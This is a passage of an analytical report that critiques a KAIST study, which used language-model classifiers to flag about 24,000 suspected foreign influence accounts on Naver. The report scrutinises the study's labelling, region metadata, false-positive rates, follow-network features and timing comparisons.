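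The team used 80% of the machine-labelled comments to train three small Korean language models and the rest to check their progress. KcELECTRA performed best. Its original developer had trained it on Korean online comments, which exposed it to slang and misspellings. It has about 0.1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its average F1 on the human-labelled test comments was 0.7222, marginally higher than that of the GPT-4.1 version that had labelled its training data. A model trained on another model's labels can match that model's accuracy because some of the labelling errors cancel out over tens of thousands of examples.

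The comment classifier, as this report calls the finished model, performed very unevenly across its tasks:

| Judgement | Agreement between annotators (alpha) | F1 for the label | F1 for the rationale span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign origin | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.82 |
| Moral emotion | 0.512 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Country condemned | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Country praised | 0.706 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Troll comment | 0.813 | 0.93 | None |

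The 0.93 for troll comments is a strong score, but it measures the classifier's agreement with Kim and colleagues' own labels on a set they had deliberately filled with known accounts and emotional comments. They had also dropped the 48 comments without a majority label, which probably made the test a little easier. They report no comparable test on a random sample from the pool, where troll comments would be rarer and precision could be considerably lower.

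### Marking the words that count as evidence

KAIST presents the rationale spans as the main advance over earlier detectors, which could blacklist an account without showing why. The comment classifier produces these spans by tagging every token (a word or part of a word) as B for the beginning of a span, I for inside it or O for outside it. In the invented comment "The president is a national disgrace", the span for condemnation might be "national disgrace". The model would tag "national" as B, "disgrace" as I and everything else as O. A separate set of tags would mark "president" as the target.

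The complete system contains 18 classifiers. Two give yes-or-no labels for foreign origin and troll comments, three assign emotions and targets, and 13 mark spans of text. The spans help a human reviewer see quickly what a comment is about. Because separate classifiers produce the labels and the spans, the marked words are a prediction of what a human annotator would highlight, and not necessarily the reason for the label.

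The low scores for the targets are more worrying. An F1 of 0.44 for the country condemned means that the marked words often differ from those that people chose. Some differences will be harmless, such as marking "President Moon" where a person marked only "Moon". But a moderator would need better evidence than this to justify a decision to a user, and the study later uses the same spans to count which politicians the suspected accounts attacked. The span for foreign origin scores much higher, at 0.82, but the marked words can include the writing region itself. In that case, the author is called foreign simply because a metadata field contains a foreign region.

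### What the writing-region marker records

Kim and colleagues call the region marker "IP-based" but do not define it further. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and services use it to estimate the user's country. The team collected public comments and their metadata through Naver's public interface, so it presumably received the region from Naver and never saw the addresses.

The Girls' Generation example gives the best clue to what the field contains. The field lists two regions for a single comment, but a person normally posts a comment from one place, so the regions are probably places the account has posted from at some time. Japan is missing, although the commenter claims to live there. The list may be incomplete, the commenter may have used a connection in another country, or the claim may be false.

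If the list does cover an account's whole history, it could make comments written in South Korea look foreign. A Korean engineer might spend six months at a factory in the neighbouring state, comment on the news from there, and then return to Seoul. Both countries would appear on the engineer's list, and an angry comment about the president written in Seoul years later could count as foreign. An ethnic Korean from China who lives in Seoul and visits relatives every New Year could have the same two countries listed, and perhaps also a Chinese-sounding username and some unusual Korean.

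The team's rule might spare the engineer the label, because in one passage they infer a foreign location from the region marker "and non-native linguistic features". If the label requires both, a Korean who writes like a native speaker should not get it. But another passage lists the region alongside usernames, grammar and cultural expressions as possible evidence, without requiring any combination. The ethnic Korean resident might meet either version of the rule. Kim and colleagues do not discuss Koreans abroad or Chinese residents of South Korea, although these are the people most likely to be mistaken for foreign agents under the first question.

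A user in China who wanted to hide could appear to be in Korea by using a residential proxy, which sends traffic through an ordinary household's internet connection. *한국 IP인데 접속지는 중국…주거용 프록시가 흔드는 'IP 신뢰'* (Park Jin-hyung, 2026), an article in the newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the security company Silent Push counted more than 10,000 Korean IP addresses that relay traffic from China, but only about 400 Chinese addresses that relay traffic apparently from Korea. These are counts of addresses, not of people or Naver comments, and most of the traffic may have nothing to do with news. But they suggest that a region marker is more likely to miss a disguised user in China than to mistake a disguised Korean for a user in China.

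The marker is therefore best at finding people who do not hide their location. A competent influence operation would avoid leaving a foreign region in its metadata, though operators who are careless, low-budget or not expecting anyone to look might still leave one. But students, emigrants, business travellers and nationalists acting on their own would leave the same trace, and there are probably many more of them.

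### How often ordinary accounts get the label

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the foreign-origin label is too broad. On average, 31.24% of an ordinary account's comments received this label, and 22.35% counted as troll comments. Bu reported Naver figures showing that only 2.6% of comments on 13 April 2020 came from abroad.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Naver counted comments, while Kim and colleagues calculated a percentage for each account and then averaged the percentages, so an account with one comment counts as much as an account with thousands. If three accounts each post one comment that gets the label, and seven others each post 100 comments that don't, the average per account is 30%, but only 3 of the 703 comments, or 0.4%, have the label.

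The suspected accounts show this effect. On average, 67.19% of a suspected account's comments counted as troll comments, but only 4,123,962 (27%) of the 15,054,072 comments by known and suspected accounts did. If the averages for ordinary accounts are inflated to the same degree, about 9% of ordinary comments would be troll comments. All of these should have foreign authors, so the foreign share would still be more than three times Naver's figure for all countries combined. This estimate is rough because the two groups may differ in how comments are spread among accounts.

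The figures could also differ for other reasons. Naver's figure covers the whole site on a single day, while the pool covers nearly two decades and comes mostly from articles that attracted the known accounts. Naver located each comment by its connection, whereas the foreign-origin label can also depend on language, usernames and perhaps an account's earlier locations. Naver may also have missed people who used proxies.

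These differences probably don't account for everything. An average of 31% across four million accounts is what the study would have found if 1.26 million accounts had received the label on every comment and the rest had never received it. Few people would argue that foreign states had that many writers on one Korean website. Kim and colleagues evidently don't believe it either, since they describe the four million accounts as non-trolls and called troll comments relatively rare when they were preparing the training data.

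A small manual check also points to overlabelling. Three researchers read 20 comments by each of 100 randomly chosen people who had commented on the same articles as the known accounts. All three agreed that 81 of the 100 had posted no troll comments in the sample. Even if the other 19 had posted only troll comments, the average share per person would be 19%, compared with the classifier's average of 22.35%. With only 100 people, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but the manual average was probably far below 19%, since it would be surprising if all 19 had done so.

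The final labels are also inconsistent with the rule that a troll comment must condemn South Korea or a rival, or praise the major neighbouring state or a partner. Among ordinary accounts, the average shares of comments in these four categories were 18.21%, 0.53%, 0.40% and 0.0004%, which add up to about 19.1%. Under the rule, the average share labelled as troll comments could not exceed that total, but it was 22.35%. On average, at least 3 in every 100 comments from these accounts therefore got the troll label without a qualifying emotion and target.

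This happened because a separate classifier, trained on GPT-4.1's examples, predicts the final label from the comment and the metadata instead of calculating it from the three answers. GPT-4.1 had already made the same kind of mistake. It labelled 17,751 comments as troll comments but gave qualifying targets to at most 16,963. Applying the rule directly would have removed these contradictions with almost no extra work.

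The label can still be useful despite the high rates. Suspected accounts received the foreign-origin label on 81.25% of their comments on average, compared with 31.24% for ordinary accounts. A noisy measure can help separate two groups when a second model combines it with other evidence, as KAIST's account classifier does with 24 measurements. But several of those measurements come from the comment classifier. If it repeatedly mislabels comments by Korean emigrants or Chinese residents as foreign, averaging its labels will not cancel the error.

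### The paraphrasing test

A classifier can score well for the wrong reasons. If the known accounts often used a particular insult, the model might learn to detect that insult and still do well on test comments from the same accounts. To check for this, Kim and colleagues had two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, rewrite the 1,000 test comments.

In one version of the test, the rewriting model received only the headline and the comment, with instructions to write like a native Korean commenter and to keep the meaning, attitude and tone. In the other, it also received the human labels for emotion and targets and had to preserve them. The new comments shared almost no phrases with the originals. Their average BLEU score, which measures overlapping sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.013. A measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical.

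The comment classifier's macro F1 was 0.8411 on the original comments. On versions rewritten without the emotion labels, it was 0.8209 for GPT-5 and 0.8088 for GPT-5-mini. On versions rewritten with the labels, it was 0.8540 for GPT-5 and 0.8404 for GPT-5-mini. The versions without labels are the stricter test, because a rewriting model that is given the label may express the emotion more plainly. The classifier lost only two or three points on them, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorised the phrases the known accounts used most.

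The test is less informative about foreign origin. The team rewrote the comments, but there is no sign that it changed the usernames or writing regions, which would still have pointed to the original answer. The results even suggest that the model relies on usernames and regions. Rewriting a comment in the style of a native Korean should remove clumsy grammar and foreign expressions, so a classifier that recognised foreigners by their Korean should have become much worse at identifying them.

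It apparently did not. The macro F1 is the average of five scores, one for each kind of label, and the score for foreign origin was 0.996 before the rewriting. Even if the foreign-origin score alone had caused the largest fall in the average, that score would still have been about 0.83. It could have fallen further only if other scores had improved. Kim and colleagues do not give the five scores separately and conclude only that the classifier had captured the intended emotions and target countries.

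A more direct test would keep the comment's text and change or hide its list of regions. If a comment is no longer labelled foreign when its list changes from South Korea and the neighbouring state to South Korea alone, the classifier is relying mostly on the list. Hiding the username as well would show how much the model can infer from the Korean text. The researchers already had everything they needed for this test, which would also have shown how easily an operator with a Korean proxy and a language model could avoid the label.

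### Comparison with X-Troll

*X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead processes an account's posts as a sequence over time and classifies whether the account belongs to a state-sponsored operation. It combines four small add-ons to a language model, which specialise in evaluative language, the presence of propaganda, particular propaganda techniques and the detection task itself. It then marks important words and generates a short explanation.

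X-Troll's training data had a firmer basis than an outside institute's reading of comments. Twitter, which could consult its own account records, had banned the accounts, attributed them to two Russian operations and one Chinese operation, and released their posts. The data contained 358 of these accounts and nearly 3,700 others. With all four add-ons, X-Troll reached an F1 of 0.885. In a harder test, its best version scored only 0.648 with no examples of the task and 0.717 with five. These scores are not directly comparable with KAIST's, because the tasks and data differ. Next to them, though, KAIST's 0.996 for foreign origin seems to reflect the model's access to a region field more than its analysis of language.

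The two systems' explanations also differ. X-Troll uses the words it selects to make its classification, but it had no human-marked examples to learn which words are good evidence. The KAIST team had such examples and could measure how closely its spans matched human judgement, but its spans are less directly connected to the labels.

Tian and colleagues also show a case in which X-Troll wrongly classed a genuine user as a troll after selecting phrases such as "human civilization" from a discussion of world politics. The error was easy to recognise because a human reader could see that the marked words were ordinary political talk. A reviewer has much less to check when the rationale span is only the region a comment was written from, since a paid agent in Shenyang and a Korean exchange student in the same city would have the same region.

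## How 151 labelled accounts led to 23,998 suspected ones

The comment classifier makes too many mistakes to justify accusing someone over one angry comment, so Kim and colleagues built a second model, the account classifier, to decide which accounts to flag. It combines the average label across all the comments they had from an account with ten facts about the account's behaviour to produce one score. They built it from the 70 known accounts and 81 others they had checked and cleared, 151 labelled accounts in all. They then ran it on the remaining 4,047,680 accounts in the candidate pool, nearly 27,000 for every labelled one.

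### Twenty-four measurements of each account

Fourteen of the 24 measurements are averages of the comment classifier's output. For each label, such as foreign origin, the comment classifier gives every comment a probability between 0 and 1. The account's average is

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

where n is the number of the account's comments in the data, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities for that label. Four comments with foreign-origin probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15 give an average of 2.40 ÷ 4, or 0.60. Counting yes-or-no labels would give two out of four, or 0.50, and would treat the doubtful 0.40 in the same way as the 0.15. The team calculated the average for foreign origin, for condemnation and praise in general, for condemnation and praise of each of the five target categories, and for the final troll label.

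The other ten measurements describe how the account behaves:

- the number of comments
- the hours between its first and last comment
- the average length of its comments
- the average likes, dislikes and replies per comment (three measurements)
- the self-duplication ratio, which is 1 − (different comments ÷ all comments), so that an account with 100 comments and 80 different texts scores 0.20
- the share of its comments that exactly match a comment by a known account
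- how many known accounts it follows
- how many known accounts follow it

An account's average score doesn't show how many comments it is based on. An account with a single comment in the pool, scored 0.98 by the comment classifier, gets a higher average than one whose 5,000 comments average 0.70. The account classifier also receives the number of comments, so it could learn to give less weight to averages based on few comments, but only if its training examples included such accounts. Kim and colleagues' examples probably included none, because the known accounts had written about 5,000 comments each and every cleared account had at least 20.

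The measurements also cover more of some accounts' histories than others. A regular Naver user whose only comments in the pool were posted under two of the selected articles on the same evening would appear to have been active for only a few hours. Such a record looks nothing like those of the known accounts, which probably keeps many casual readers from being wrongly flagged. Accounts with follow links to the known accounts are more likely to be wrongly flagged, because their fuller histories make them look more like the known accounts whatever they wrote.

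### Choosing the 81 cleared accounts

A classifier needs examples of both groups it has to tell apart. The team had manually checked 100 accounts, and it used the 81 that all three researchers agreed were free of troll comments as examples of innocent accounts. It left the other 19 out of training and testing.

Leaving the 19 accounts out makes sense for training. If some of them did belong to an influence operation, labelling them innocent would train the classifier on wrong labels. But leaving them out also makes the test easier and inflates the classifier's score, because the hardest innocent accounts to recognise are the ones with a few comments that look like troll comments.

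The 19 accounts were a fifth of the sample. If accounts like them are equally common in the whole pool, there are around 770,000 of them, and the test doesn't show how many the account classifier would flag. The team could have checked this with little extra work by training the classifier on the 151 accounts and reporting its scores for the 19.

The test is also partly circular. The researchers cleared the 81 accounts by applying three questions about origin, emotion and target. The comment classifier labels comments on the same three questions, and 14 of the 24 measurements are averages of those labels. Accounts chosen because they had no troll comments in a sample will have low averages for troll comments, so a high score partly confirms that the classifier can reproduce the researchers' rule. The comment classifier had also been trained partly on comments by the known accounts, so the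 two stages did not have fully separate test material.

### A test with about nine mistakes

Kim and colleagues tried four standard algorithms. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. The other three use decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions such as whether an account follows more than two known accounts. A random forest combines the predictions of many separate trees, while LightGBM and XGBoost add trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones.

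With only 151 labelled accounts, the team used ten-fold cross-validation instead of setting aside a separate test set. They divided the accounts into ten groups of about 15, trained each model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. SVM reached an F1 of 0.91, random forest and LightGBM 0.93, and XGBoost 0.94.

An F1 of 0.94 here corresponds to eight or nine mistakes, and 0.91 to about 13. The best and worst algorithms therefore differ by four or five accounts, and XGBoost beats the runners-up by one or two. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the mistakes were false positives, which is more important than the total for a system used to accuse people.

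If four of the mistakes were false positives, the rate would be 4 in 81, or about 5%. At that rate, the classifier would have flagged about 200,000 innocent accounts in the pool. It flagged 25,381 in all, so its false positive rate there cannot have been much above 0.6%. The lower rate is a good result, but it also suggests that the 81 cleared accounts were not much like the accounts in the pool.

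### What separated the known accounts from the cleared ones

To see which measurements mattered most, the team used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual measurements. Averaged over the labelled accounts, the five largest contributions came from:

1. following known accounts
2. self-duplication
3. the average probability of praising the major neighbouring state
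4. the average probability of foreign origin
5. average likes, with more likes pointing towards an innocent account

Little in this list is specific to an organised operation. A paid commentator might well match four of the five items, but so would a Chinese student in Seoul who writes fondly of home, repeats a favourite argument and gets few likes from Korean readers.

The final troll label and condemnation of South Korea are both missing from the top five. They may still be informative, because a tree-based model can use either of two measurements that rise and fall together, and SHAP may then assign importance to only one of them. The ranking also describes only the 151 labelled accounts, so it does not explain why the classifier flagged any particular account in the pool, where the mix of people is very different.

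### From 25,381 flags to 23,998

The team ran the ten XGBoost models from the cross-validation on every account and averaged the models' probabilities. This flagged 25,381 accounts. The team then removed 1,383 that had no troll comments, leaving 23,998 suspected accounts, or 0.59% of those searched.

Removing the 1,383 accounts was sensible. By the team's own definition, they had been flagged wrongly, and they made up about 1 in 18 of the original flags. Checking the labels was enough to find these errors, but errors among the remaining accounts are harder to find, since all of those accounts have at least one comment with the troll label, and so do many ordinary accounts.

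The precision of the final list depends on how many accounts in the pool really have links to a foreign operation, which nobody knows. The following figures are this report's own calculations, not the KAIST team's, and are based on the generous assumption that the classifier caught every account with such links.

| Foreign-linked accounts in the pool | False alarms on the list | Precision | False positive rate | False alarms expected among 81 innocent accounts |
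|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23,498 | 2% | 0.58% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 18,998 | 21% | 0.47% | 0.38 |
| 20,000 | 3,998 | 83% | 0.10% | 0.08 |

A false positive rate of about 0.6% could produce the entire list without any foreign operation on Naver. At a rate of 0.1%, most of the list would be correct. The test included too few innocent accounts to distinguish between these rates, since the expected number of false alarms among its 81 is below one in every row. Even zero errors on those 81 accounts would rule out only rates above about 3.6% with the usual 95% confidence, because a classifier with that rate would still have a 5% chance of making no errors. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent accounts and no errors.

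An account with a high score can still be unlikely to be a target. Of the 151 accounts used in training, 70 were known targets, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only where nearly half of all accounts are targets. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, about 10.4 times the starting odds of 70 to 81. If 5,000 of the pool's 4 million accounts are targets, the starting odds are about 1 to 800, and the same evidence raises the chance to only about 1.3%. Kim and colleagues mention no correction for the difference between the share of targets in training and in the pool.

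According to Naver figures cited by Bu, 0.41% of the comments on 13 April 2020 came from China. If the same share of accounts in the pool belonged to people writing openly from China, including every exchange student and business traveller, there would be roughly 16,600 of them, fewer than the 23,998 on the list.

The comparison is more awkward for comments. The suspected accounts wrote 13% of all comments in the pool, five times the share that Naver traced to all foreign countries. The two figures are only loosely comparable, but the gap is large. If most of the list is correct, most of those comments probably came through connections that looked Korean. Yet a visible foreign region is one of the main clues for the foreign-origin label. One group that could fit both facts is Chinese residents of South Korea who sometimes comment while visiting China.

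People could check the list much more directly by examining a random sample. Among 50 suspected accounts, about 42 would be real targets if precision were 83%, and about 10 if it were 21%, so even a small sample would distinguish between the two. Reading the comments could not by itself establish who was behind an account, but it would show how many accounts were listed because of a mislabelled joke or a single insult to a president. Reviewers who also had Naver's login records would be the most useful.

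Kim and colleagues' June preprint reports no manual review of a random sample of suspected accounts. The final paper's abstract does not mention one either, nor does KAIST's announcement, which described the technology as able to "precisely detect" traces of influence operations. Without such a review, the study has no measured precision for its main result.

### The follow network

Kim and colleagues regard the known accounts as "an internally connected cluster". On average, known accounts had 63 followers and followed 34 accounts, while cleared accounts had 23 followers and followed one. A typical known account followed about two other known accounts and was followed by about two. No cleared account followed, or was followed by, a known account.

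The contrast between the known and cleared accounts is real, but some of the figures exaggerate it. The team reports that mutual following was 138 times as common among the known accounts. But the cleared group's average is consistent with just one mutual follow among 56 accounts, so a second would have halved the multiple. One known account followed 27 others on the list, nearly a fifth of all the follows within the group. The team also describes the known accounts as reaching outwards, but they had almost twice as many followers as accounts they followed.

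No cleared account had a link to the known ones, which is also unsurprising. Only 3,703 accounts in the pool did, fewer than one in a thousand, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain none. The account classifier's training data therefore included no innocent people who followed a known account, though some people must do so because they enjoy the comments or want to argue with them.

The follow links may even have helped to identify the known accounts. allkpop's *Security research team analysis reveals China has been manipulating netizen comments* (2023) reported that the Gachon University team cited mutual following as one reason to doubt that its suspected accounts were ordinary people. INSS's method remains unclear, but if it used the same clue to compile its list, the classifier has relearned a rule used to select the accounts.

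Most of the suspected accounts nevertheless lie outside the follow network. Combining the team's counts gives three groups:

| Connection to the known accounts | Accounts in the pool | Suspected accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow link and comments on the same articles | 2,820 | 981 | 35% |
| Follow link only | 883 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Comments on the same articles only | about 4,044,000 | 23,012 | 0.6% |

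Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't rely solely on the follow network and can also recognise accounts by their content and behaviour. The table supports the first point, because accounts with only a follow link were no more likely to end up on the list than accounts with none. A link alone therefore rarely caused a flag, although many of the 883 may be accounts that the known ones follow, rather than accounts that follow them.

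A sceptic would question the 23,012 accounts in the last row, which make up 96% of the list. They neither follow known accounts nor are followed by them, so the strongest measurement does not distinguish them from the 81 cleared accounts. The classifier flagged them on weaker evidence, such as repetition, praise for the neighbouring state, the foreign-origin label and a lack of likes. But its F1 of 0.94 comes from a test in which it could also use the follow links to separate the two groups. Kim and colleagues do not report the score without those links, which they could have obtained by removing two columns from the data and retraining.

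That missing score applies to nearly the whole list. It might be almost as high, which would make the team's reading much stronger. Until someone calculates it, the 981 accounts that share both articles and follow links with the known accounts are the better-supported part of the list, and a human reviewer should probably start with them. Even for these accounts, the links could mean that like-minded people found one another in the comments.

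### Higher scores on the same labels

Kim and colleagues make several comparisons to show that the suspected accounts differ from ordinary ones, the most extensive of which covers six of the comment classifier's labels. On average, 57.16% of a suspected account's comments condemned South Korea, 1.85% condemned rivals of the neighbouring state and 1.11% praised that state. These shares were 2.7 to 3.5 times the averages for ordinary accounts. The differences were statistically significant for all six labels.

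But the account classifier had used averages of these labels to choose the accounts, so the flagged accounts were bound to differ from the rest on those averages, and a significance test would detect the difference. The team also removed the accounts with no troll comments before making the comparison, which pushed the averages further apart. The result confirms that the software worked as designed, but does not show whether the flagged people worked for anyone.

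### Words from the neighbouring state's language

The team also counted words from the neighbouring state's language in the rationale spans for foreign origin, after removing the writing region, which appeared often in every group. Both the known and the suspected accounts used such words significantly more often than ordinary accounts, and a larger share of the foreign words they used were distinct.

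This is better evidence than the label averages because it is based on particular words and excludes the region field. It is still only partly independent, because the team counted words inside the spans that the comment classifier had marked as signs of foreign origin, and accounts with many such signs were more likely to be listed.

The measure of variety is the number of different foreign words divided by the total number of foreign words. This ratio tends to fall as a collection grows, because common words recur and new ones become scarce. Groups of very different sizes can therefore have different ratios even if their members write in the same way.

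Kim and colleagues do not explain how they decided that a word belonged to the neighbouring state's language. This could matter because Korean writers also use Chinese characters, especially to abbreviate presidents' surnames, and such characters appear among the most common targets in the study's results. The team counted only words in spans for foreign origin, which probably excluded most of these characters, but a list of the words would have let readers check.

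Taken at face value, the language check supports the claim that many suspected accounts belong to people who know the neighbouring state's language. It is probably the study's best evidence of a foreign background, but it is much weaker evidence of an influence operation because, as with the writing region, people with nothing to hide are the most likely to leave such traces.

### Identical comments

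Copied text can be good evidence of coordination, particularly when it is long and the accounts are supposedly unrelated. The team looked for comments that exactly matched one by a known account, leaving out very short ones. It found matches for 930 suspected accounts (3.88%) and 6,941 ordinary accounts (0.17%), so a suspected account was about 22 times as likely to share a comment with a known one.

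The suspected accounts, however, had written about 612 comments each in the data, roughly 25 times as many as the ordinary accounts, which had written about 24 each. Every extra comment is another chance of a match. Per million comments from each group, about 63 suspected accounts and 71 ordinary accounts had a match. This adjustment is rough because one account can have several matches, and Kim and colleagues report that suspected accounts with matches tended to have more of them. But most of the apparent difference could come from the suspected accounts writing more.

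More than 96% of the suspected accounts shared no comment with any known account, so most of them were not simply copying comments, if they were working together at all. Matching comments ranked last of the 24 measurements, with an average contribution of zero, and Kim and colleagues say they report the overlap as context, not as independent validation.

### Activity over time

The remaining comparison uses the timing of comments, which was not among the 24 measurements. The team calculated the percentage of each group's comments that fell on each day, week or month. It then used the Pearson correlation to measure how closely each group's series followed that of the known accounts. This correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

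| Correlation with the known accounts | Suspected accounts | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Weekly | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Monthly | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The right-hand column is notably high. Four million people supposedly unconnected to the known accounts still matched their timing fairly closely, partly because everyone reacts to the same news and partly because of how the team built the pool. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the suspected accounts were more synchronised than shared news exposure would explain.

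The statistical test shows that the gap between the two correlations is too large to be chance, but not what caused it. It may also overstate the certainty, because the standard version treats each day as independent, whereas a busy day on a news site usually follows another busy day.

The difference in activity is again an obvious alternative explanation. People who comment hundreds of times probably follow politics regularly, and any two groups of such people will both comment more when there is big political news, unlike people who comment twice a year about baseball. A fairer comparison would use ordinary accounts with about as many comments as the suspected ones, on the same kinds of article. If the gap remained, it would be evidence of a connection. The team had the data for this comparison but does not report having made it.

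The timing check comes from an earlier study of the American discussion site Reddit. In *TROLLMAGNIFIER*, Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 335 accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian-sponsored and 335 randomly chosen accounts that had interacted with them or posted under the same titles. They excluded suspended accounts from the second group but, unlike KAIST, did not read through it to remove doubtful cases, which made their test harder in that respect. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.978 and then flagged 1,248 of 53,763 accounts.

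The flagged accounts' comments had a correlation of 0.553 with those of the known Russian accounts, compared with 0.334 for accounts the classifier had not flagged. For submissions, the posts that start a discussion, the figures were 0.5 and 0.068. The correlations are lower than on Naver, but the gap between flagged and unflagged accounts is wider, especially for submissions. On Naver, shared attention to the news explains much more of the pattern, so less of it can be attributed to coordination.

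Saeed and colleagues also checked individual accounts for signs that their classifier had not used. Of the 1,248 accounts, 298 had since been deleted or suspended, 304 had deleted some of their posts, 66 were created on the same day as a known Russian account, and 359 had used one of ten keywords typical of the known accounts. In total, 824 accounts, or 66%, showed at least one sign.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the keywords included "people", "money" and "news". Without the keywords, at most 54% of the accounts showed any other sign, and Saeed and colleagues do not give the corresponding share for accounts they had not flagged. Many innocent people also delete old posts. The researchers acknowledge that they "do not have definite proof" that the flagged accounts belonged to the operation.

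Saeed and colleagues checked for accounts their classifier had missed, but their sample was too small to establish much. Two researchers read posts by 20 unflagged accounts, and one of them thought two of the accounts looked like trolls. Saeed and colleagues concluded that the classifier's false negative rate was at most about 10%. But 10% of the unflagged accounts would be more than 5,000, over four times as many as the classifier had found, so it would have missed most of the trolls. The true number was probably much lower, because the researchers were looking for inflammatory or insincere posts, which real people also write.

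Even so, two of their signs, creation dates and suspensions, would be useful on Naver. If a cluster of suspected accounts had opened on the same day as known ones, or Naver had later suspended the cluster for other reasons, that would be hard to explain by a shared interest in politics or native language. Kim and colleagues don't report creation dates or suspensions.

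## What the suspected accounts wrote between 2006 and 2025

Kim and colleagues combined the 23,998 suspected accounts with the 70 known ones. They analysed only the 4,123,962 comments that the comment classifier had labelled as troll comments, 27% of everything these accounts had posted, hoping to separate the messages of a possible campaign from memes and idle talk. Nobody has established how many of the accounts have any foreign link, so the results describe the whole group, including any accounts without one.

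Analysing only troll comments partly determines the result in advance. The label is meant for comments that condemn South Korea or a rival of the major neighbouring state, or that praise that state or a partner. If the same accounts also condemned the neighbouring state or defended South Korea, those comments were mostly among the 73% that the team excluded. They would have helped to identify propagandists, because someone who insults both governments is more likely to be a bad-tempered reader. Comments condemning the neighbouring state are not rare in the pool. Among the 49,745 comments that GPT-4.1 labelled for training, 3,184 condemned that state and only 1,424 praised it.

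The team published a few translated examples. One begins "A demon race, the Koreans, and a demon state, South Korea". The commenter calls military conscription slavery and mocks Koreans for complaining about forced labour from 70 years ago. In another comment, the writer says that "Korea does not seem suited for American-style democracy" and should learn from the neighbouring state's socialism.

The second comment openly advocates a foreign system of government. The first is harder to attribute, since many young Korean men also resent conscription. The forced labour is almost certainly what Japan imposed during its colonial rule, a grievance that China shares. A propagandist for the neighbouring state would have little reason to ridicule that grievance, especially as the team counts Japan among that state's rivals.

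### Condemnation and praise

Condemnation of South Korea was the most common kind of troll comment throughout the period, under presidents of both camps. It peaked in 2018, when the accounts posted 675,107 such comments, about 65 times the 10,345 that praised the neighbouring state. That year they also posted 20,254 comments condemning that state's rivals and 108 praising its partners. Kim and colleagues infer that the accounts were trying to influence domestic debate through hostility instead of openly promoting a foreign country.

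Suspected and ordinary accounts both condemned South Korea far more often than they praised the neighbouring state or condemned rivals, and in similar proportions. Based on each group's average shares, comments condemning South Korea outnumbered those praising the neighbouring state by about 51 to 1 among suspected accounts and 46 to 1 among ordinary ones. They outnumbered comments condemning rivals by about 31 to 1 and 34 to 1, respectively. Comments from suspected accounts received all three labels more often.

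These ratios are rough because they use averages per account and the labels contain errors. Still, four million ordinary accounts share the preference for condemnation, so it is poor evidence of a foreign strategy. People who comment on political news mostly complain, and mostly about their own country.

### The peak in 2018

All four kinds of troll comment became more common from 2017 and peaked around 2018. Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is the dispute over THAAD, an American missile defence system deployed in South Korea, which grew until the neighbouring state retaliated economically. The other is a change in that state's military doctrine in 2017. Citing a US Army publication on how China fights, they write that the state formally adopted closer cooperation between its military and civilian organisations, as well as "cognitive-domain operations", which aim to influence what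 people think.

Both explanations are based on timing. The team does not report how many comments mentioned THAAD or whether that number rose and fell with the dispute, though it could have checked both with a text search.

The mix of comments doesn't fit either explanation especially well. In 2018 the accounts condemned South Korea 33 times as often as they condemned the neighbouring state's rivals. Either explanation might lead one to expect more anger at the United States, because THAAD is an American missile system and Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists weakening the US alliance among the Chinese military's aims in South Korea. This isn't decisive, since some of the anger over THAAD may have been directed at the Korean leaders who accepted it. The doctrine explanation has a further problem, because a permanent change in how a military works should have a lasting effect, but the comments peaked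 after about a year.

Domestic politics provides other possible explanations. Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 after his predecessor's impeachment, and the Druking vote-rigging scandal broke in early 2018. Jeong and colleagues looked for known cases of coordinated voting in partisan online communities. They identified more than ten thousand comment threads with a high likelihood of coordinated voting and found a significant increase in recent years. Political commenting was apparently becoming more organised in this period without need for foreign help.

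The 2018 peak is also a peak in the number of comments, which depends on how busy Naver was. Kim and Noh found that commenting grew significantly between 2008 and 2020. It can also fall quickly, and Asia Economy's *War Against Malicious Comments* reported that Naver's daily total dropped from 867,011 on 28 February 2020 to 334,925 a few months later. Asia Economy's *Naver News Political Comments Drop by Over 60% Compared to Previous Presidential* (2025) put the number of political comments at 8.7 million during the 2022 presidential campaign and 3.3 million during the 2025 one. The 2025 campaign came after the study's data end, but the drop gives an idea of how much the totals can change.

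Even if suspected accounts wrote the same share of Naver's comments every year, the number they wrote would rise and fall with these totals. Dividing each year's troll comments by the pool's total for that year would remove much of this effect, but not the distortion from building the pool around the known accounts. Kim and colleagues use such a share when they study elections, but give only counts for the 20-year trend.

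Naver also tightened its rules in the peak year. Since April 2018, it has limited users to three comments per article, according to Kang's *Naver Strengthens Comment Policy Ahead of Presidential Election*. The limit would rarely have affected the known accounts, which together averaged 1.4 comments on each article where any of them commented.

### New accounts around elections

Nam reported that about 51% more suspected accounts became newly active around elections than at other times. To get this figure, Kim and colleagues dated each account by its first comment in the pool, then compared weeks within 30 days of a presidential, legislative or local election with all other weeks.

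| Weekly average | Other weeks | Election weeks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New suspected accounts | 22.61 | 34.19 | 51% |
| New ordinary accounts | 3,893 | 4,828 | 24% |
| Suspected share of new accounts | 0.82% | 0.91% | 11% |

The last row is the relevant one because elections attract new commenters of every kind. If the number of new suspected accounts had risen by 24%, as it did for ordinary accounts, an average election week would have had about 28. It had 34, so about six a week need a separate explanation.

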